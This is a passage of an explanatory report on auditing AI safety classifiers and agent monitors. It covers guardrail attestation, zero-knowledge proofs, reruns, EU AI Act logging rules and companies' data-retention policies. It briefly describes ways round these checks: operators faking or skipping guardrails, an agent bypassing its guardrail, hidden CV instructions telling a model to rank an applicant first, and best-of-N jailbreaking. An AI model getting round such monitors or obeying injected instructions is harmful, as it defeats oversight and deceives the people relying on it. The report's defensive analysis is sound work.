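Attestation can work with a secret classifier if someone trustworthy has examined the classifier and approved its measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for an agency that scores grant applications with a language model and wants to keep the scoring rules from applicants. The signed record links a hash of the original application, a hash of the cleaned-up text given to the model, the measurement of the model and rules, and the result.

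Image services need both input hashes too, because they often shrink a picture before scoring it. An operator that shrinks pictures outside the enclave could give the classifier a blank image instead and obtain a genuine attestation of a low score. Bicakci's clean-up step also runs outside the enclave, so an auditor would have to repeat it to confirm that the two hashes come from the same input.

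*KNOX* (2026) describes a system that attests each decision of a monitor watching an AI agent. For each type of attestation, the paper lists the values the signature covers and what a verifier may conclude from them. One type ties the agent's policy to the prompt and regulations behind it, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and timed such a system for AI agents. They wanted to catch developers who advertise a guardrail (a safety classifier or similar check) and then skip or weaken it.

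Their enclave first loads and measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. It then loads the developer's agent as secret data, so the developer does not have to publish the agent's instructions. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper. The signature covers the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the response.

The signed values do not include the guardrail's score or verdict, so a reader has to infer from the wrapper's source code that the response passed. An operator that wanted attested decision records would need to include those records in the hash. In one version, where the agent itself can offer an attestation after a high-stakes question, the hash also omits the user's message.

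Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. Every change caused verification to fail, as intended.

The enclave made guardrail checks and responses 25% to 38% slower. A check by Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier with eight billion parameters, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying it took about 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for a small ordinary one. It cost 18.5 times as much mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and software in memory.

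These figures do not include the overhead of running a classifier in an enclave, because Llama Guard 3 ran outside it. The wrapper called the model over the internet through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The attestation therefore shows that unaltered code was set up to send the text to OpenRouter and act on the reply, but whoever hosted the model could have run a different one. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services, but a regulator who wants to know what image-safety 3.2 did would need its weights to be inside the measured enclave.

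If each attestation takes 100 milliseconds, one enclave could produce about ten a second, nearly twice the rate at which Grok posted images during the scandal. A busier service could create a signing key inside the enclave, attest to that key once, and use it to sign every record. Xie and colleagues tie an attestation to the key of an encrypted connection in a similar way.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 found 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56. *RSafe* (2025) gives an F1 score of 0.939 for the same classifier on internal English-language benchmarks. An attestation that the classifier ran would be equally valid in both cases.

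A dishonest developer can also test harmful answers against a public guardrail until one passes, then publish it with a valid proof. An agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, which the enclave does not execute.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a particular classifier gave a particular score without revealing the classifier's weights. It does not depend on a hardware maker. In outline:

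1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Programmers rewrite the classifier as equations between whole numbers. Functions that are awkward to express this way become look-ups in a fixed table of correct answers.
3. The operator runs the classifier and commits to the intermediate values.
4. Random challenges, which the operator could not predict when it made those commitments, determine which combinations of the equations it has to show are true. If any value is wrong, the proof will almost certainly fail.

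Most of the work in a neural network is adding up products. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how sumcheck can check a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. This makes checking quick, but the operator still has to process every term. The proofs also use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8- and 16-bit numbers.

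The proof covers only the equations that somebody wrote down. The paper for the first version of Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI described zero-knowledge attestation of policy decisions, but the released software contained what Beshane now calls a "dummy" circuit, a set of equations unrelated to those decisions. A proof made with that circuit could be mathematically valid and still be no evidence that the policy had run. Beshane removed the circuit from the second version, which relies on signatures and does not claim to prove that the policy ran. Beshane writes that supporting such a claim would require either a trusted measurement of the program or equations that actually describe it.

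Proofs for models the size of Llama Guard 3 have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took over six minutes for a model with seven billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a calculation by a model with 32 billion parameters in a minute and a half, for 6.4 cents. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

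| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 megabytes | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 megabytes | 17–21 seconds |

If Sable's proving time and monetary cost fell in proportion to the size of the job, proving one decision by an eight-billion-parameter classifier on 1,000 tokens would take between five and six seconds and cost about 0.4 cents. These estimates may be too low for short inputs, because when Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning, the proving work due to the fixed weights stayed nearly constant from 64 to 2,048 tokens.

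At that price, proving a decision for each of the 490,000 images that Grok posted per day would cost around $1,900 a day and keep 32 graphics processors busy, assuming an image took as much work as 1,000 tokens. An auditor can instead demand proofs for 300 records, picked at random after witnesses have signed the tree head. Those proofs would cost a little over a dollar in total, and if 1% of the scores are false, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The operator would have to keep all the inputs until the auditor had picked the records.

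Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. This is harmless for Llama Guard 3, whose weights are public, but not for an operator's private classifier. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it is limited to 1,024 tokens and to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Llama Guard 3 is not a mixture-of-experts model. FlashProve's commitment to the weights must also be renewed after about 16 million requests, or roughly a month at Grok's peak rate.

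Both systems prove what a whole-number version of the model computed, but most services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest operator could therefore be unable to prove its real decisions. The operator could avoid this by using the whole-number version as its live classifier, after testing that it still catches what it should. Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

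*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves random samples of the floating-point calculation that actually ran, with a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation without failing the check. Stricter settings require more samples and more computation.

### Running the classifier again

An auditor who has the retained picture and the classifier can check a recorded decision by repeating it. The auditor confirms that the hashes of the picture and the classifier's weights match the record, runs the classifier on the picture, and compares the new score with the recorded one.

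The scores may differ even if everyone is honest. Floating-point addition rounds at each step, so (a + b) + c can give a slightly different result from a + (b + c). A busy server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large language model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no random sampling, gave 80 different answers.

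Classifiers are more consistent than models that generate text, because they choose between a few labels instead of thousands of possible next words. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of their verdicts with 16-bit numbers (bf16) and none with 32-bit numbers. At Grok's peak, a 0.14% rate would still produce nearly 700 mismatches a day without any tampering.

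The auditor has to use the same number format as the operator. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), 32-bit reruns of a small decision model with different batch sizes changed none of 2,294 decisions, but switching to bf16 changed 21. The decision record should therefore include the number format, and preferably the hardware and software versions.

Mismatches are most common in close cases. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a text classifier's label changed in 30.6% of cases when the probabilities of its two most likely labels differed by less than 0.01, compared with 0.18% when they differed by at least 0.25. So if the record shows 0.79, the threshold is 0.80 and the rerun gives 0.81, the auditor learns very little. Scores can also change a lot without changing the label, as they did for the text with the largest probability shift, 0.567.

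A single odd score is therefore weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues designed a method for generated text that first measures how much results vary between correct runs on trusted hardware, then flags a provider only if a whole batch of results falls outside that range. Applied to safety scores, the method would reveal a service that had used the wrong classifier for a week, but probably not one that had falsified a single score near the threshold.

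Operators can remove most of this uncertainty in advance. Karvonen and colleagues note that special routines give identical results for any batch size, as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. *EigenAI* (2026) bases its method for settling disputes on runs that match bit for bit. If runs are reproducible in this way, any difference between the record and a rerun would mean that the record was wrong or that the two runs had used different inputs or setups.

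When a monitor model writes out its reasoning before raising an alert, its output is harder to reproduce because it usually picks words partly at random. If the operator records the seed, the number that fixes those random choices, the auditor can rerun the model with the same choices. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the seed was the same, but one different word could still lead the monitor to a different conclusion.

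Getting the materials may be harder than running the classifier. The operator has to keep every retired version, and may refuse to hand over weights that would help attackers get past the filter. If the auditor instead sends pictures to a copy that the operator hosts, the operator could run a different classifier. One solution is to put the auditor's copy in an enclave, but then the auditor has to trust the hardware again. The inputs may also be gone, because operators delete many of them for privacy. A user can sometimes supply a picture that the service released, but only the operator ever had the pictures it blocked.

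### Whom the verifier has to trust

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The hardware maker or cloud provider, and whoever inspected the program | The attestation, the expected measurement, and the input and record |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the equations and the checking software | The proof, the commitment to the weights, and the input and score |
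| Re-running | The auditor's own computer and estimate of normal variation | The input, the weights and the exact settings |

Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. That is reasonable for a small developer who rents Amazon's machines, but if Amazon were the operator under investigation, it would be vouching for itself. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as differences in timing. Xie and colleagues exclude these attacks from their guarantees.

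A zero-knowledge proof avoids that dependence, though its software can have bugs. Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the security of FlashProve's protocol. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all match. Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof, but when an auditor re-runs a decision, everyone else has to take the auditor's word for the result. A regulator that can demand the weights and inputs may still prefer to re-run decisions, since re-running needs neither special hardware nor a rewritten classifier.

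Neither a proof nor a rerun shows when the classifier ran. An operator could release pictures unscreened at 14:10, score them at 14:50, and log the genuine scores before the 15:00 tree head. An attested wrapper can prevent this if it also controls the release, for instance by holding each picture's only decryption key until the classifier has scored that picture.

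## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

A company that runs safety classifiers may have no legal duty to keep any of the records described so far. The European Union's main logging requirement for AI is Article 12 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which covers only high-risk AI systems. Most of these do a job listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people by their faces. The rest belong to products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, which already have to pass safety checks.

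The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a software firm that sells a recruitment system is a provider, and an employer that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

### Automatic logs for three purposes

Article 12 is short. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant for:

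- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, chiefly to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the regulation doesn't prescribe a log format or specific fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Its logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

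The Act sets no minimum log content for any other high-risk system. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives credit scoring as an example. Providers must decide which events are relevant, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises deriving them from the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. A provider could therefore leave a classifier's threshold out of the log if it could argue that none of the Act's three purposes for logging required it.

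### Keeping the logs and handing them over

Article 12 only requires that the system can produce logs. Article 19(1) requires providers to keep them, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

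Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. Mahale points out that when a system relies on several outside services, there may be no single company that has the whole record. He also compares the six months with the ten years that a provider must keep its technical documentation. An applicant who challenges a rejection after a year might find that the description of the filter still exists but the record of its decision is gone.

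Under Article 21(2), a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. This duty too covers only logs under the provider's control, and the authority gets only the detail the provider chose to record.

The logs also support two continuing duties. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, to check whether it still complies. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and then to investigate them. If a recruitment firm discovered that its filter had been wrongly rejecting applicants of one ethnic origin for months, it would need records of the filter's decisions to work out how many people were affected. Until the firm had informed the authorities, Article 73(6) would also forbid it to alter the filter in a way that could affect a later evaluation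 of the causes, such as by retraining it.

### The dates

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official reason for the delay, which Mahale quotes, was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

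| Duty | Article | Who has it | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | 12 | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | 19(1), 26(6) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Give authorities access to logs | 21(2) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Investigate serious incidents | 73(6) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision to the person affected | 86 | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

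Article 12 applies to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply can get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new regulation clarified which systems qualify.

Mahale observes that the postponement left a sixteen-month period in which a rejected borrower has a right to an explanation and a provider has a duty to investigate serious incidents, but the Act does not yet require anyone to keep the logs that an explanation or investigation would draw on. This gap is less serious for explanations, because Article 86 requires an account of only the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale accepts that a lender can provide this without tracing every step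 inside the system.

### A recruitment filter and a chatbot filter

Whether a safety classifier's decisions belong in these logs depends mostly on the system it protects.

Suppose a provider builds a recruitment system on another company's language model. Some applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs, such as white text telling it to rank them first, so the provider adds a classifier that blocks these CVs. The classifier also blocks a security researcher whose CV describes her work on this kind of attack, so she gets no score and isn't shortlisted.

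Recruitment is a high-risk use under point 4(a) of Annex III. The applicant lost her chance at a job because of the block, so the provider could hardly treat it as irrelevant to identifying risks. The log should probably include the CVs that passed as well. To find out whether the classifier blocks one group of applicants more often than another, the provider needs to know how many from each group passed. This reading follows from the purposes of Article 12, but the article does not mention classifiers, and a provider might reach a different conclusion about which decisions to log.

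The company that supplies the language model may run its own classifier, and the recruitment firm may see only an error message when that classifier blocks a CV. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the provider of the recruitment system is responsible for compliance, even when it lacks technical information that only the model's supplier has. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The recruitment firm could use that contract to obtain the classifier's decisions. Without such a term, the classifier's score might be in a log that the firm doesn't control and that the supplier has no duty under Article 12 to keep.

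A general chatbot is not high-risk under Annex III, because answering questions and making pictures are not on the list. Guarding a chatbot does not make a classifier high-risk either, because Annex III includes safety components only for critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water supply and road traffic. Even if Article 12 had been in force in December 2025, it would not have required xAI to log which pictures Grok's filters let through.

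If an employer starts ranking job applicants with a general chatbot that its maker did not intend for recruitment, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to meet the logging requirements, though the chatbot company would have most of the records.

### What makers of general-purpose models must record

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Under Article 53, providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

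Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and track and report serious incidents. Neither article requires a record of each classifier decision.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering of inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard, and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs as a possible way to monitor a released model. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their safeguards for at least ten years and documentation on serious incidents for at least five.

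Under the Code, a report on a serious incident should also explain which inputs and outputs led to it, and whether the safeguards failed or someone bypassed them. A company would struggle to explain this without its classifiers' scores and thresholds. But the Code does not require it to record every decision before an incident, so the evidence may depend on what the company happened to keep. An ordinary scandal may not meet the Code's definition of a serious incident, in which case no report is due.

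### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-proof logs

Companies that sell logging tools often describe Article 12 as stricter than it is. In *EU AI Act Article 12*, a post on the website of the vendor AgentLair, Pico (2026) calls tamper-evident logging of AI agents "not optional — mandatory". On the same day, AgentLair (2026) acknowledged in another post on the site that Article 12 doesn't explicitly require this.

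The second post is right about the text. Article 12 has no rule on hashes, signatures or any other protection for a log. Other vendors acknowledge this, including FireTail, in *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), and OriginStamp, which sells timestamping. A provider could store its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit and still comply with the article's wording.

The vendors' better argument is that a log is weak evidence to someone who distrusts its keeper if the keeper can change it without detection. They infer that the Act must implicitly require something stronger. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's Futurium forum whose author appears to offer a verification tool, contrasts a record that only its author can vouch for with one that a stranger can recompute.

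That is a good reason to want a tamper-evident log, and the commercial interest behind it does not make it wrong. But it goes too far as a reading of the law, because courts and regulators routinely use business records that someone could have edited, and decide how much weight to give them. Article 99 of the Act also allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The threat of a fine may deter a provider from handing over an edited log, but it does not help an authority discover the edit.

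AgentLair bases its claim on two other articles. The first, Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, with protections that suit the risks. A provider might protect its logs to comply, since an intruder could erase the signs of an attack. But a provider's own employees aren't third parties, and a log entry isn't obviously an output. Article 15 therefore offers some support for protecting logs against hackers, but almost none for protecting them against the provider.

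The second is Article 73, which prohibits altering a system before informing the authorities about an incident. The rule concerns the AI system, so it is debatable whether it covers the logs. If it does, it makes some changes to them unlawful but doesn't require a way to detect those changes, and it has no effect on edits made before anyone recognises an incident.

The idea that the Act demands tamper evidence may also come from compliance checklists. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act into practical checks, two of which call for "tamper-evident logs". They take these checks from an audit manual by ISACA, a professional association for auditors, and from ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. Their checks for Article 15 include stress tests and simulated attacks but nothing on protecting logs.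 An auditor using such a list may well expect a hash chain, but that expectation comes from audit practice rather than from the Act.

### The two logging standards

Technical standards could specify what Article 12 leaves open. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Mahale searched for such a standard in September 2026 and found none.

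ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI systems in general, is the closer of the two logging standards to publication. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it reached its final draft in spring 2026, and ISO's *Artificial intelligence* then listed it as in the last weeks of production. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), summarising an earlier draft, describes three occasions for writing a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring such as performance or safety checks, and human intervention.

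A classifier decision fits the second of these well, but the draft's list of contents mostly concerns errors, such as error codes, severity, retries, escalation and recovery. A classifier that scores a harmful picture 0.49 and lets it through produces no error message. The draft also covers secure storage, backups and rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It sets no fixed format, though an annex offers a sample data structure.

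The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and is meant to become the harmonised standard for Article 12. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and that publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That publication date would leave providers six months before the logging duty begins. It is also three months after the Commission's request for the standard expires, according to Mahale.

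Parts of the draft would be useful for logging safety decisions. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could hardly do that for a filter without recording the filter's version and threshold. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, which could cover a classifier failing to return a score. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months.

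AgentLair describes prEN 18229-1 as heading towards signed and hash-chained entries. The draft has a clause on log protection, but CEN's free sample includes only its heading. Even if the final text requires a hash chain, companies can show compliance with Article 12 in another way, since harmonised standards are voluntary.

Mahale's sharpest criticism is that the Act and the Commission's request for a standard each leave the content of the logs to the other. The Act names three purposes for logging and leaves the details to standards. The Commission's request has only two sentences on logging, which tell the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12. The standards bodies therefore have to supply details that no binding text requires.

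The draft's table of contents suggests that they have begun to do so, with separate clauses on events that point to hazards, modifications and problems after release. Mahale acknowledges that the finished standard could narrow the gap. But a standards committee, which can include AI company representatives, would still write it, and a provider that chose a different method would not have to record the same events.

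### The Spanish guide

The *Guía de registros* (2025), published by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, contains more practical advice than either binding text. It came out of a trial in which companies tested the Act's requirements with the authorities. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the postponement. It may matter outside Spain, because AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the series of guides as a basis for the Commission's own guidance.

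The guide lists information that a log typically contains. Much of it would belong in a good decision record:

- a unique identifier, and the date and time of each action;
- the user or system that recorded the event;
- the model, its version and its configuration settings;
- the input data, where it came from and what type it was;
- the result, any alerts, and links to related records.

A provider that fully logged "configuration settings" would include a classifier's threshold, but the guide does not mention thresholds by name and treats its list as typical rather than compulsory. In the guide's example of a system that helps decide promotions, the log includes the candidates' scores, the evaluators' comments, the decision and its justification, and alerts about possible discrimination.

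To protect the logs, AESIA recommends access controls, redundant servers and regular reviews. It suggests that an independent professional who has no role in developing or administering the system could be in charge of capturing the records. The guide says companies should authorise and document every deletion, and keep any record that is part of a legal case. These measures would make casual tampering harder. But the guide defines integrity as the absence of *unauthorised* changes, and a company's management can authorise a change to its own log. AESIA does not recommend hash chains or outside witnesses.

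### When a compliant log cannot settle the question

A log can satisfy Article 12 and pass every cryptographic check yet still be useless for answering a particular legal question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) examines yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a human could have intervened. He argues that a log can support such a finding only if it shows which legal category an event belongs to and the relation between events that the answer depends on.

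A log might show that a monitor raised an alert at 14:10:05 and that an AI agent emailed a file to an outside address at 14:10:06. To decide whether the human oversight that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems was possible, a regulator would need to know whether anyone on duty had the power to stop the agent and whether the email would have waited for them. Even if a hash chain preserved both entries perfectly, they would not show this or whether the file contained personal data.

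Kamimura's refusal format is somewhat more useful than a bare list of events because it links each outcome to its ATTEMPT and can record a risk category. But a label such as "NCII_RISK" does not establish that a picture met a legal definition of intimate imagery or that the woman in it had not consented.

Janssen claims only that the two kinds of information are necessary. A record can contain both and still be false. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same legal questions using different kinds of log, but he has not reported results. He also concedes that his criterion would be trivial if the logs in use already contained the information. The criterion matters least for simple questions about the filter itself. A record of the classifier's version, score and threshold would provide much of the evidence needed to show whether the operator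 had followed its own written policy, and that may be all an authority needs to know at first.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* raises a similar objection about work that people and AI systems share. It argues that logging inputs, outputs and error messages is not enough to comply with Article 12 when a failure comes from confusion over who was in charge. It proposes also recording who had authority at each stage, when a human checked the work and who owned the final decision. In the recruitment example, those fields could show whether a recruiter ever saw that the filter had blocked the security researcher's CV. They would also make the log a detailed record of the recruiter's own work, which an employer could misuse.

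### California, New York and China

California and New York regulate the largest AI developers mainly through published plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires developers to log a classifier's decision on each request.

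SB 243, a narrower Californian law, comes closer to requiring a record of safety decisions. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report every year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, so they have to count at least one kind of safety decision. The report won't show how many users in danger the system missed.

China imposes the most direct duties. Its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated images, require providers to screen user inputs and system outputs, and to keep network logs. When providers find illegal content, they must act on it, keep records and report it to the authorities. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to keep records when they discover someone using the service for illegal activities. The Cybersecurity Law sets a general minimum of six months for keeping network logs.

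A Chinese image service would thus have to document much of what its filters catch, though these rules do not require it to record a score or threshold for each decision, or to link records cryptographically. Chinese law also bans some political speech, so the authorities can use the same records to identify people who tried to say something forbidden.

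## How long AI companies keep flagged conversations and classifier scores

AI companies decide how long to keep conversations and their classifier scores unless a law sets the period. The period they choose limits how long anyone can check a logged decision against the conversation behind it. In 2026 Anthropic lengthened the period for business users of its most capable models, then made some concessions when customers objected.

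### Published retention periods

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a user on a consumer plan deletes disappears from the history at once and from the company's storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the same limits apply to flagged chats from business customers, whose API traffic (requests sent by their own software) Anthropic otherwise deletes within 30 days.

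These are upper limits, so Anthropic could delete a score after a week without breaking its terms. They also apply only to flagged chats. If a classifier scores a request 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80 and lets it through, the terms set no retention period for that score, although an investigator looking into a missed case would want it most.

If a classifier flags a user's harmless chat in December 2026, Anthropic may delete the chat in December 2028 and keep the score until December 2033. For the five years in between, nobody could find the mistake by reading the chat or re-running the classifier on it, unless the user had kept a copy.

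In 2025, OpenAI by default kept abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. These logs could include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. When ChatGPT users deleted chats, OpenAI erased them within 30 days unless it needed them longer for security or legal reasons. Qualifying organisations can set their own retention period, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. In 2025, Google kept prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. It kept human-reviewed chats from the consumer Gemini app for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

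### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers have a zero data retention term in their contracts, which means the operator does not keep their prompts and outputs. Classifiers still score each request as it passes through. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention on every platform that offers such models, including other companies' clouds. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. Anthropic has since extended the rule to later versions, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Covered Models*.

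Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage, extortion and the use of a stolen company login may also involve many small tasks that each look harmless.

This is a good argument for keeping data longer than a single request, but not for keeping it 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claimed detection required exactly that period. An attacker who knew the limit could spread the work over a longer time. It also doesn't follow that Anthropic has to hold the data itself, which is what customers objected to.

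Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they had to notify clients and rewrite contracts whenever another firm would hold their data. Some also had strict rules on who could see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose the questions. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models.

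The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no general ban on keeping data for 30 days for security, so Willing's additional claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too broad. The customers' contracts and confidentiality rules were a more definite obstacle.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

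### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI accepted that single requests are not enough to detect misuse. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

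Under the system, customers can keep their prompts and responses on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions together. If these systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

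OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can investigate it using its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant content. The one exception to zero retention predates the new system. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

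In August, early customers were testing Private Safety Processing. OpenAI planned to begin a rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether the company kept to that schedule. In late November, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models processed them. Any safety classifier would then have to run inside the same hidden environment.

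### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design the company developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. A public beta opened on 23 November, and eligible organisations can now use it on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

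The published accounts describe roughly this process:

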